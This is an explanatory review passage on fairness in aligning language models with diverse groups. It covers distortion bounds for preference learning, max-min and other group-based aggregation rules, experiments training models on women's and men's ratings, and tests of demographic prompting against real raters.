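Every calculation so far counts people without weighting them by how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so the chatbot is trained to leave it out. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but it deprives some low-income students of information they need to afford college.

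Counting preferences may hide a gender difference in how strongly people hold them. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's survey, women rated safety measures as more important than men did. If a woman and a man both prefer the safer of two responses, their comparisons are identical, even if she cares about safety far more.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much benefit people can lose because of this missing information. They suppose that each person gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each answer. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit any policy could achieve to the average benefit the method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means that, in the worst case, people get half of the average benefit that was possible.

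The result depends on β, which measures how reliably people choose the answer that benefits them more. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

Without a limit on how far training can move the model, the distortion of ordinary preference learning is at most the square of that number. Nash learning achieves the minimum distortion.

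| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for ordinary preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99% | 2.53 | 6.42 |

More reliable choices make things worse because they carry less information about how strong people's preferences are. When people choose somewhat at random, those with weak preferences are less consistent than those with strong ones, but once nearly everyone picks their favourite every time, weak and strong preferences look the same.

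The proof uses a small group with strong preferences. Suppose a fifth of adults, roughly the share under 30, get a benefit of 1 from A and nothing from any other answer. Everyone else gets nothing from A and 0.1 from any other answer. With β at 5, A wins about half of its comparisons against each alternative, and the alternatives tie with one another. The comparisons therefore don't show that A is better, even though it provides an average benefit of 0.20 and the others provide 0.08.

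These are worst cases, and typical losses could be much smaller. Gölz and colleagues found that when training must keep the model close to its starting point, the distortion of ordinary preference learning can grow exponentially with β. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) finds that distortion grows only in proportion to β in a version that caps extreme rewards, if the compared responses come from the starting model itself. This suggests that how developers collect comparisons matters as much as the voting rule.

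Both analyses concern the average person. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured distortion separately for each group, using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person and learned from these either one mixture of coffees for everybody or one tailored to each person's groups. With a single mixture learned by Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28. Serving the coffees with equal probability, without learning anything, gave 1.12, and tailoring gave 1.08.

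The shared mixture served women, people aged 45 and over, and people with less coffee expertise worse than the tailored one did, and the gaps were largest for these three groups. For everyone combined, tailoring barely changed distortion, which was 0.99 with tailoring and 1.005 without it. Distortion can fall below 1 because the benchmark is the best single mixture. Women were less than a quarter of the respondents, which would have pulled the shared mixture towards other people's tastes. Brodkey and colleagues chose these groups partly because their preferences had differed from the overall pattern in a separate sample, so the study is weak evidence of how large such gaps usually are.

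### Objections to group-based rules

One objection to the max-min rule is that whoever defines the groups largely decides the result. Suppose 52.5% of women and 52.5% of men prefer answer A to a question about taxes, but 20% of Republicans do. The model always answers A if the developer applies the rule by gender, but chooses A or B with equal probability if the developer applies it by party. Nothing in the rule favors one division over the other.

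Covering many groups at once reduces this problem. Brodkey and colleagues' method gives every listed group a guarantee relative to the best single policy for that group, even when groups overlap. The data it needs grows slowly with the number of groups but quickly as the smallest group shrinks. If the smallest group is 5% of the population, the method needs about ten times as many comparisons overall as it would if that group were half the population. Someone still has to choose which groups to list, and guarantees for women and for people over 45 do not cover women over 45 unless they are listed too. Developers could also group people by how similarly they rate responses, ignoring demographics, but such groups are harder to explain to the public than age groups.

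A second objection is that max-min gives small groups a veto. Suppose 45% of a group that makes up 2% of the population prefer A, along with 90% of everyone else. Always answering A would serve 89% of people. Under max-min, the model would instead choose between A and B at random, which raises the share served in the small group from 45% to 50% but lowers the overall share to 50%. Sampling error can lead to the same result even when most of every group prefer A. If 55% of a group prefer A, a sample of 100 members will show a majority for B about 13% of the time, and the more groups a developer checks, the more likely at least one such error becomes.

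The floor described above answers much of this objection, because a floor of 40% would leave the default unchanged in this case. Defenders of max-min can also reply that a veto is appropriate when the small group could lose something serious, as in the Pell Grant example. That is a good argument for protecting people from serious harm, but it does not justify a coin toss over a mild difference in taste.

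Max-min also faces an objection of principle, for which Wojtowicz and colleagues cite a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. He showed that if a society's choices under uncertainty meet standard conditions of rationality, and it is indifferent between options whenever all its members are, then it must rank options by a weighted sum of individual benefits. Max-min breaks those conditions because it can rank a coin toss between two answers above either answer. Its supporters can respond that fairness between groups is worth some inconsistency, and Harsanyi's theorem does not determine what the weights should be.

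Group rules don't account for how strongly people feel. Serving 50% of women and 50% of men is unequal if the women who lose out are much worse off than the men who do. One comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that doesn't care from one split evenly between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues describe work showing that two comparisons per person can be enough under certain assumptions, and that the time people take to choose also helps indicate how strongly they feel.

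Asking people directly how much they care is simpler, but it gives them a reason to exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a rater who thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. By reporting 0, the rater lowers the average from 5 to 4. The median would stay at 6, but using it discards most of the information about how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

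Some rules remove the incentive to lie. One is random dictatorship, which Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse, where the system follows the preferences of one person picked at random. In the example, it would answer A 52.5% of the time and serve 50.5% of women and just under 50% of men. This nearly matches the max-min result without requiring anyone to define the groups, but the rule doesn't account for how strongly people feel.

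## Experiments that train models on different groups' feedback

To find out how much a model's behaviour depends on whose ratings it was trained on, researchers have to train a separate model on each group's ratings and compare the results. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this for women and men in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. Models trained on women's ratings were slightly less toxic than models trained on men's, but several technical choices mattered more than the raters' gender.

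### Ratings of responses about gender

The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, including 549 women and 510 men. Each person rated five responses drawn at random from a pool of 1,761, so about three people rated each response. Participants rated their agreement that a response was toxic, stereotyped, helpful, emotionally aware, and sensitive and open, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

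All the prompts concerned gender, and some were hostile, such as one about why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". The researchers generated the responses with a small open model without safety filtering, and sometimes told it to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. Women and men would probably disagree less about ordinary conversations.

Ali and colleagues report that men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and that people aged 51 to 60 found them 40.6% less helpful than the youngest group did. These percentages are differences in odds, not in points on the rating scale. The researchers merged the five answers into three (disagree, neutral and agree) and fitted an ordinal regression, which estimates how much a trait changes the odds of giving a higher answer instead of a lower one. The odds ratio for men's toxicity ratings,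 compared with women's, was 0.821. If half of women agree that a response is toxic, their odds of agreeing are 1 to 1. Men's odds are then 0.821 to 1, so 45% of them agree, a gap of about 5 percentage points.

The table converts other results in the same way. The last column supposes that 50% of the comparison group agrees.

| Judgement | Groups compared | Odds ratio | p-value | Share of first group agreeing |
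|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Men with women | 0.82 | 0.002 | 45% |
| Toxic | Conservatives with liberals | 0.94 | 0.50 | 48% |
| Stereotyped | Men with women | 0.79 | < 0.001 | 44% |
| Helpful | Ages 51–60 with 18–30 | 0.59 | < 0.001 | 37% |
| Helpful | Over 60 with 18–30 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 48% |
| Emotionally aware | Conservatives with liberals | 1.27 | 0.01 | 56% |
| Emotionally aware | Black with White raters | 1.44 | 0.001 | 59% |

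Unusually, gender mattered more than politics for judgements of toxicity and stereotyping, but it made no clear difference to the other three judgements. Seven of the 70 such comparisons in the regression looked significant, when three or four would be expected to by chance. The gender gap on stereotyping would remain significant after a strict correction for that many tests, but the gap on toxicity would not.

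The age result is harder to interpret. People aged 41 to 50 and those over 60 rated helpfulness much as the youngest group did, so ratings did not decline steadily with age. But only 46 participants were over 60, and their odds of giving a higher rating could be anywhere from 37% lower to 31% higher than the youngest group's. Age had no clear effect on toxicity ratings, whereas younger raters in DICES were more likely to call a conversation unsafe.

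### Models trained on women's and men's ratings

Ali and colleagues trained seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, all without the usual safety restrictions. They used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the better-rated response in each pair more likely and the other less likely, without a reward model. They trained one copy of each model on women's toxicity ratings and another on an equal number of men's. GPT-4o mini then scored the toxicity of the models' responses from 0 to 1.

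Averaged across the seven models, the copies trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's (p = 0.002, margin of error about 0.022). Training on women's toxicity ratings made no clear difference to emotional awareness. In separate comparisons, models trained on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness scored 0.049 higher on it than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between models trained on White raters' and Black raters' ratings was 0.046. The judge scored emotional awareness as present or absent, so these gaps are only roughly comparable with the one for toxicity.

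In another experiment from the same study, training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the gap between the women's and men's models. The table shows how much more the first option in each row lowered toxicity than the second did.

| Choice in training | Difference in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| Five-point scale instead of two options | 0.044 |
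| Every rating instead of the majority's | 0.084 |
| DPO instead of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method | 0.139 |

Women's stricter ratings alone should not explain why the models trained on them were stricter, because DPO only uses which response in a pair has the better rating. If women rated every response exactly one step more toxic than men did, both groups would still prefer the same responses. Women and men may instead have ranked some responses differently. Or men may have given more responses the same rating, which would leave fewer usable pairs from men even though both groups supplied equally many ratings.

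The agreement across seven models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all seven were trained on feedback from the same people. If the women in this sample happened to include a few unusually careful raters, every model would show the effect. Training models on two random halves of the raters would show how large a gap can arise by chance, but none of the study's four experiments made this comparison.

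Using a language model as the judge also adds uncertainty. Two experts checked 50 responses, and their judgements agreed with GPT-4o mini's 85% of the time on average. In the offensiveness datasets described earlier, GPT-4o mini's ratings were about equally close to women's and men's, but closer to White raters' than to Black raters'. The judge is therefore unlikely to explain the gender gap, but it could have contributed to the gap between models trained on White and Black raters' feedback.

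The experiment also did not test whether women preferred the models trained on women's ratings. Women often disagreed with one another about toxicity, and so did men. Agreement within each group was only 0.38, where 1 is perfect, so a model trained on one gender's ratings learns from people with varied views. Ali and colleagues did not train models on different age groups' ratings, because age had affected only ratings of helpfulness.

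### What to do when raters disagree

Raters gave the same response different ratings in 85.3% of cases, counting even the difference between "agree" and "strongly agree". Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling these differences and measured how much each reduced toxicity compared with the untrained models. The five methods left very different numbers of ratings for training, calculated here from the size of the dataset.

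| Method | Ratings left | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each response | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Take one rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | About 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than using the majority vote did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters is useful information, and that majority votes and consensus filters suppress minority perspectives. A simpler explanation for the result is that filtering leaves the model with less training data.

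The method that uses only unanimous responses discards about 85% of all responses, which could explain much of its poor result. The remaining responses may also be too alike. If raters agree mainly on responses that are obviously harmless, the training data contains few clear contrasts between good and bad ones.

The number of ratings cannot explain why averaging did so much better than majority vote, because both methods leave one rating for each response. Preserved disagreement cannot explain it either, because averaging hides disagreement. Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 give the same average as three ratings of 3. Yet averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating.

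The most likely reason is that averaging uses all three ratings to estimate a typical view, while majority vote often uses only one. Three people choosing among five options often give three different answers, and the researchers broke such ties at random. With ratings of 1, 2 and 4, majority vote could return any of the three, while averaging gives about 2. This would also explain why majority vote did barely better than taking a single rater's answer.

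The results therefore support using all the ratings a developer has paid for, but they are only weak evidence that minority views improve a model. A direct test would compare 260 unanimous responses with 260 others chosen at random, or keep every rating for fewer responses so that the total stayed at 1,761. Even then, lower toxicity would not show that the model represented minority views better.

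### Training for the worst-served group

Researchers have also trained models under the max-min rule, mostly with invented groups. In its first experiment, *MaxMin-RLHF* trained GPT-2 to write film reviews for a majority that wanted positive reviews and a minority, 20% of the data, that wanted short ones. Max-min training produced positive, short reviews, while ordinary training with one reward model produced positive but long ones.

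The method can be used without knowing which group each rater belongs to. It starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that person's choices. It then retrains each reward model on the choices of the raters assigned to it, and repeats these two steps. During the final training, it repeatedly identifies the worst-off group and adjusts the language model in that group's favour.

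A larger experiment used a model with seven billion parameters, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model predicted the smaller group's choices correctly 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. When the groups were the same size, the figure was 70%.

GPT-4 then chose between the trained model's responses and the original model's, judging by a group's preferences. Averaged over three pairs of groups, the trained model's win rate for the disadvantaged group was 45% after ordinary training on the ten-to-one mixture and 57% after max-min training. But the max-min models learned from an even mixture of raters. Ordinary training on an even mixture gave 53%, so the max-min rule itself added only about 4 points. The test had 50 prompts, so each win rate has a margin of error of up to about 14 points.

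Training a separate reward model for each group also works poorly when a group is small, because its model has little data to learn from. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film review experiment and found that max-min training served the minority poorly unless the minority supplied about 20% of the data. The paper's alternative uses everyone's ratings to learn what people's preferences have in common, and uses each group's own ratings only to estimate how much weight that group gives to each quality. If young and old people both value accuracy and brevity but weigh them differently, the model needs to learn only the weights separately. This improved win rates by up to 20% over max-min training.

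The problem matters more for age than for gender. Women and men each make up about half of most rater pools, but people over 60 were only 4% of participants in Ali and colleagues' study. A developer applying the max-min rule by age might know too little about older people's preferences to serve them well.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) uses real opinions but groups them by country. During training, it gives more weight to the groups whose opinions the model currently matches worst. On international survey questions, this improved results for the worst-served group and narrowed the gap between groups. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also found that training on averaged preferences served minority groups worse, but it used controlled data and left tests on real preference datasets to future work.

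None of these experiments trained a model for the worst-served gender or age group. Two related projects use people's real traits. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) weights feedback to make it demographically representative, but it aims to represent the whole population rather than protect the worst-served part. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) predicts people's ratings from traits that include gender. Its model beat the alternatives for every demographic group on toxicity ratings, where raters were diverse and often disagreed. On politeness ratings, it only tied with the best alternatives for gender and education. Such a model could supply the predictions that Conitzer and colleagues recommend combining, but it does not change how a chatbot behaves.

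Claims about the worst-served group need careful checking. Suppose a model scores 0.50 for older people and 0.55 for younger people, and training changes these scores to 0.60 and 0.52. Older people gain 0.10, but the lowest score rises by only 0.02 because it now belongs to younger people. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) found this problem in a study that improved prompts instead of training models. In one of its tests, a change in which group scored lowest hid an improvement for Amharic speakers. In another, the gain for the worst group was no larger than chance could produce. None of the four gains for particular groups carried over to either of two other models.

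### Learning from what people do

Collecting ratings from enough people of each gender and age group is expensive. In *ALPHA*, Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) instead collected about 1.5 million adverts from Meta's public library, which records how each advert's audience was divided by age, gender and region. They adjusted these figures for the size of each group in the US census, and treated a group as more interested in an advert if it saw the advert more than its size would predict.

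They built 50 million training examples from these records. In some, the model had to predict whether an advert would appeal more to women or men, or which age group would like it most. In others, the model had to write an advert for a particular audience or rewrite one for a different audience.

The idea works only if people who behave alike also think alike. To test this, Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured how similar pairs of groups were in the adverts they saw and in their answers to Pew surveys. Similarity in adverts accounted for about 76% of the variation in how similar regions' opinions were (a correlation of 0.87), but only 42% for groups defined by age and gender (a correlation of 0.65). One possible reason is that women and men differ more in what they buy than in what they think about politics.

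Training on the adverts still brought models closer to survey answers. On OpinionQA, a 13-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 0.89 for alignment with the American public, up from 0.84 for the ordinary chat version. When the researchers asked the models to answer as particular groups, the score rose from 0.81 to 0.84. A 70-billion-parameter model gained about 0.01 on both measures. These scores average over many kinds of groups, including income, education and party, so they do not show how much the models improved for women, men or any age group.

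A more serious objection is that people do not choose which adverts they see. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that advertisers' targeting affects the audience, but their adjustment corrects only for the size of each group. If a company shows adverts for nursing jobs mainly to women, women will appear more interested in nursing, even if men would have responded just as often had they seen the adverts. The adjustment also uses each group's size in the whole population instead of among Meta's users, so a group that rarely uses Facebook or Instagram will seem less interested in everything. A model trained this way may learn advertisers' assumptions about women and older people along with those groups' actual preferences. The training also teaches it to make messages more persuasive to a chosen group, which a developer might not want in a general chatbot.

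### Finding groups from votes

Developers can also group people by their opinions rather than by demographic traits. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, except that it left out people unfamiliar with generative AI. After the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable proposals, 275 remained. Participants cast an average of 34 votes each.

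The researchers then grouped people who had voted similarly, which produced two groups. They scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. A statement with 90% support in both groups scores 0.81, while one with 100% in one group and 50% in the other scores 0.50. They included statements that scored about 0.72 or higher. Huang and colleagues turned these into a "constitution", a list of principles that the model learns to follow when choosing between responses.

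This method can protect a minority without anyone deciding in advance whether gender, age or party matters, and it doesn't assume that women think alike. Demographic groups may fit people's opinions poorly, even on topics closely connected with gender. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) grouped people by how they judged whether tweets were sexist and trained a separate model for each of three groups. Among the 348 people who labelled English tweets, group membership had no significant association with gender or age, and every group had nearly equal numbers of women and men.

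The drawback is that a disagreement between women and men, or young and old, can go unnoticed, especially when one group is small. If the two opinion groups are equally large, a score of 0.72 requires at least 85% of all participants to agree. Since women are about half of participants, at least 70% of them must then support any rule that is included. But if an age group makes up a fifth of participants, overall support could reach 85% even if only 25% of that group agreed. If its members were spread evenly across the two opinion groups, the rule could still score 0.72.

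Rejected statements can also hide disagreements. If 95% of women and 55% of men want a rule, and both opinion groups are half women, the rule scores 0.56 and is rejected. The score doesn't show that gender was the reason. The developer would have to compare votes by gender and age to find out, and would still need another way to decide how the model should handle the disputed issue.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and an otherwise identical one on principles Anthropic had written. The public's version showed less bias on all nine dimensions of a stereotype test, including age and gender identity, and did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. On OpinionQA, however, its alignment scores were 2 to 3 points lower on a 100-point scale for every political group, from very liberal to very conservative. The researchers think this is because the public's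 emphasis on impartiality made the model more often decline to give an opinion, so its answers were less like those of survey respondents. They did not report scores by gender or age.

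## Experiments that ask a model to answer as a man, a woman or an age group

Training a separate model on each group's ratings is slow and expensive. Demographic prompting is far cheaper, because a researcher only has to tell an existing model to answer as, say, a woman or someone aged 35 to 39. *Random Silicon Sampling* (2024) reported an encouraging early result: a model given only a group's demographic make-up produced answers very close to actual American opinion, though less so for some groups and topics.

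In stricter tests, where models rate how offensive or polite a text is, telling them to answer as a woman often fails to bring their ratings closer to women's and sometimes moves them further away. Telling them to answer as a member of an age group helps some models on some tasks and makes others worse.

### What counts as success

A prompt can change a model's answers without making them more accurate. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of a Reddit comment attacking politicians who restrict what women can do with their bodies. Four women and four men rated how offensive the comment was. The table compares their ratings with those of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

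| | Not at all offensive | 2 | 3 | 4 | Very offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Model answering as a woman | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Model answering as a man | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% |
| Model with no profile | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% |

The researchers use the same alignment score as OpinionQA. Telling the model that it was a man raised its alignment with the men's ratings from 0.76 to 0.91. Telling it that it was a woman changed its answers much more, but raised its alignment with the women's ratings only from 0.64 to 0.67. Before this prompt, the model rated the comment as more offensive than the women did on average, and afterward it rated the comment as much less offensive than they did.

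A profile may improve a model's match with a group for reasons unrelated to that group. Without a profile, the models in this study gave workplace emails an average politeness rating of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, while people gave them 0.58. Profiles tended to raise the models' ratings, which brought them closer to almost everyone's. But only 5 of 11 profiles based on gender, race or both moved the ratings in the same direction as the group's real difference from the average.

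A useful control would give the model the wrong profile. If "you are a man" brings a model as close to women's ratings as "you are a woman" does, the improvement doesn't come from anything the model has learned about women.

### Answering as a woman or a man

Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Eleven were base models, and the other twelve had been instruction-tuned, meaning trained further to follow requests, which makes them more like the chatbots people use. The researchers compared the models' answers with 43,402 ratings by 971 people of the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails and the intimacy of tweets. For each text, they scored a model against a group's ratings twice, once with no profile and once with a profile stating one or two of the group's traits (gender, age, race or education).

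With no profile in the prompt, the models matched women and men almost equally well, with an average gap below 0.01. By comparison, the gap between White and Black raters was 0.047 for the instruction-tuned models. There was therefore little gender gap to correct, and adding gender to the prompt moved the instruction-tuned models slightly closer to men and further from women.

Alignment fell mainly on offensiveness, where alignment with women dropped by 0.035. That is equivalent to 14% of the model's answers each moving one step further from women's on the five-point scale. Alignment with Black raters fell by 0.074, and alignment with Black women by 0.087.

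Any profile can shift a model's ratings, so the difference between its ratings under two profiles is a better guide to how it distinguishes the groups. The table gives these differences for the instruction-tuned models, calculated from the study's averages. One step on the five-point scale is 0.25.

| Judgement | Women minus men, real raters | Women minus men, models | Black minus White, real raters | Black minus White, models |
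|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | −0.003 | 0.043 | 0.070 | 0.106 |
| Politeness | −0.004 | −0.011 | 0.029 | −0.048 |
| Intimacy | 0.029 | 0.014 | 0.043 | 0.047 |

Real women and men found the comments equally offensive, but the models rated them as more offensive when answering as women. The difference is only about a sixth of a step, but it fits a familiar stereotype. The models did better on intimacy, where they got the direction of the gender difference right, at about half its real size, and came close to the real difference between Black and White raters. The answers therefore reflect some real group differences, but a user couldn't tell when to trust them.

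Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, asked nine models, including GPT-4, how offensive or polite a person of a given gender or ethnicity would find a text. They compared each model's single rating with the group's average. Naming a gender or ethnicity did not consistently reduce the error. For example, naming the ethnicity helped GPT-3.5 predict how offensive Black raters would find a text, but made both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worse at predicting how polite those raters would find one. Some models refused to answer many of these prompts, which could have affected the results.

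In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tried every combination of up to nine traits with five models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. They measured agreement with people's ratings on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, giving partial credit for near misses. Gender alone was the best prompt only when Llama judged the sentiment of a text. On offensiveness, no combination of traits helped three of the five models, and adding gender or age consistently made them worse. On politeness, four of the five did best with no traits in the prompt.

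These three studies all take their offensiveness and politeness ratings from the POPQUORN dataset, so they overlap more than they seem to. Women and men barely disagree in those ratings, which makes the data good for detecting invented differences. But the data cannot show whether a gender prompt would work on a question such as nuclear power, where the real gap between them is 30 points.

Results are somewhat better on survey questions. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) compared a small model, Phi-3, with ten groups of respondents to the World Values Survey, including women, men and two age groups. Prompting the model to answer as a member of a group brought its answers closer to that group's for every group except liberals. Since nearly every profile helped, some of the gain may come from telling the model to answer as any person.

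### Answering as someone of a particular age

Occhipinti and colleagues divided raters into eight age bands, from 18–24 to 60–69. With no profile in the prompt, most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest raters and most base models to the oldest, though the pattern varied by task. Asking instruction-tuned models to answer as someone of a given age made no clear difference to their alignment with any band, and did not reliably correct their lean toward the youngest.

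The effect of profiles also depended on the prompt's wording. A second version of the prompt gave the profile in the first person, as if the model were answering an interviewer. With this wording, profiles lowered the instruction-tuned models' average alignment with each of the eight age bands and with every gender, race and education group. Base models' alignment still improved for every group.

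This was a weak test of whether models capture how ratings vary within an age band. Each text had about six ratings spread over eight bands, so the researchers were often comparing a model with one person's rating instead of a distribution. The gender comparison had about three raters per group for each text.

The clearest benefit Kamruzzaman and colleagues found came from age prompts, which raised Mistral's accuracy at identifying the emotion in a text by 12.9 percentage points and Qwen's by 3.8. But every demographic prompt lowered the accuracy of Gemma and DeepSeek on the same task. In *The Generation Gap*, described earlier, age prompts did not bring ChatGPT's answers closer to those of Americans on most topics.

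*Demographic Prompting at Scale* reports the best of many prompts, so some of its gains may be partly due to chance. The toxicity dataset has eight traits, which makes 255 possible combinations. Even if traits only added noise, the best of 255 prompts would probably beat the single prompt without traits. So the cases where the prompt without traits still won are stronger evidence than the cases where it lost.

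The same problem affects the paper's main conclusion, that one to three traits work best and including all eight does harm. There are 70 ways to choose four traits out of eight but only one way to include all eight, so the full prompt has far fewer chances to come first than four-trait prompts do. But chance alone would favour about four traits, so the peak at one to three suggests that long profiles do some harm.

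### Who gains and who loses

In Occhipinti and colleagues' study, profiles made almost no difference to the instruction-tuned models on average, but results improved for White raters, men, and people with a college degree or only a high-school education, and worsened for Black and Asian raters, women, and people with graduate degrees. The researchers conclude that prompting with profiles helps majority groups and hurts minorities.

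That description fits the results for race well, but the other results less well. Women are not a minority, and on education, alignment rose for the least educated raters and fell for the most educated. A simpler explanation is that almost any profile makes instruction-tuned models rate comments as more offensive, and alignment falls most for the groups whose profiles raise the ratings most. Across models and profiles, the correlation between the rise in a model's offensiveness rating and its change in alignment was −0.93.

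By contrast, profiles improved 10 of the 11 base models, and the average gain was positive for every group, including women and Black raters. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore suspect that instruction tuning causes the uneven effects. It may teach models to treat an identity as a cue for greater sensitivity. But the base models' average gain was only 0.014, and they had started 0.077 behind the instruction-tuned models, so a developer would not get better results by switching to them.

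Larger models matched people's ratings better overall, but the benefit from adding a profile was unrelated to model size. No model tested had more than 70 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models could behave differently.

Kamruzzaman and colleagues looked for a property of people's ratings that would predict when prompting helps. Whether the groups within a trait, such as women and men, associated the same words with the same rating mattered more than how strongly the trait influenced ratings, which did not predict when prompting helps. Prompting may therefore work best where groups judge texts similarly and there is least disagreement to represent.

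### Exaggerated, flattened and inconsistent groups

Models prompted with a demographic profile often exaggerate real differences. Black raters judged the Reddit comments to be more offensive than the average rater did, by 0.052, but a Black profile raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.080. A user who asked such a model how Black readers would react would get the right direction but too large an effect, and a user who asked about women would get a difference that doesn't exist.

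Models also tend to give every member of a group the same opinion, which researchers call flattening. Williams and colleagues asked Phi-3 each of 193 questions 500 times for each group. Without a profile, its answers were less varied than people's. Adding a profile reduced the variety further for every group, often to a single answer.

Flattening can make a group's simulated answers less accurate than answers that ignore the group. In the survey described earlier, 44% of American women favoured more nuclear plants. A model that always opposed more plants when answering as a woman would give the most common answer among women, but would score only 0.56 for alignment with women. A model that matches national opinion would score 0.85, as calculated earlier.

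A model can match a group's average answer to every question and still represent the group badly. Suppose half of older women want stricter rules for social media, and the same half want stricter rules for AI, so 50% want both. A model that answers the two questions independently would match both averages, but only 25% of its simulated women would want both. Anyone using it to estimate support for a combined law would get half the true figure.

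Williams and colleagues tested for a related problem by comparing groups. In real surveys, a group that values family more than other groups do may also show more respect for authority. The researchers calculated how strongly each pair of questions was linked in this way across the ten groups, then correlated the links in the model's answers with those in the real answers. The correlation was only 0.16 for the prompted model, compared with 0.999 between two random halves of the real respondents.

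They also tested OpinionGPT, a version of Phi-3 with a separate add-on for each group, trained on Reddit posts by its members. Its average answers were closer to the real ones than the prompted model's for eight of the ten groups, and its answers were more varied, often too varied. But it reproduced the links between answers to different questions even less accurately, with a correlation of 0.09.

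These correlations combine all ten groups, including Germans, Latin Americans and conservatives, whose average opinions probably differ much more than women's and men's do, so they are weak evidence about gender or age in particular. The label "old people" was also loose, covering anyone born in or before 1980, some of whom were still in their thirties when surveyed. No group was made up of people under 30.

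### Correcting answers with a little survey data

If a model exaggerates in a predictable way, a developer can measure the error on a few questions and correct it on others. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) did this for 15 models and three large surveys. They trained a regression that takes the share a model gives an answer and predicts the share of people who chose it, then rescaled the predictions to add up to 100%.

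Suppose a model's answers put support for a policy at 90% among women and 50% among men. Moving every figure halfway towards 50% would change these to 70% and 50%, halving the gap. This correction works if the model exaggerates the gap, but if the model shows the wrong group as more supportive, that error would remain.

The correction raised alignment by an average of 16.3 points on a 100-point scale, and one to ten real survey distributions were often enough to train it. The gain depended heavily on how the researchers obtained the model's initial distribution. When they built it from several single answers, average scores for the main models rose from 64–66 to about 85. When they asked the models to state the percentages directly, scores started at 80 or 81 and rose to 85 or 86. Asking for percentages therefore achieved much of the improvement without any survey data.

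Adding a demographic profile raised the average score very little, from 80.1 to 81.1 with stated percentages and from 85.1 to 86.2 after correction. Most of the benefit came from fixing errors that affected all groups, rather than from representing the differences between them.

Sex was one of the traits in the surveys, but the detailed comparison by group covers world region, political ideology and income. The researchers also checked which groups lost most when they trained the correction on five examples instead of the full data. None of the ten groups they list was defined by sex or age, and the largest loss was 2.4 points. This suggests that using a small sample would not especially harm women or older people, but it doesn't show that the correction accurately captures differences between women and men or between young and old.

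### Steering a model from the inside

A model may also store more accurate information about groups than its answers show. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang estimated groups' opinions from the numbers a model computes internally before it produces an answer. These estimates matched real survey answers 52% to 66% better than the model's own answers did. The researchers also found internal features that responded to particular groups, and they could move the model's answers towards or away from a group's by strengthening or weakening those features. The 52% to 66% figures cover 22 demographic groups together, so they don't show how well the method works for women, men or any age group.

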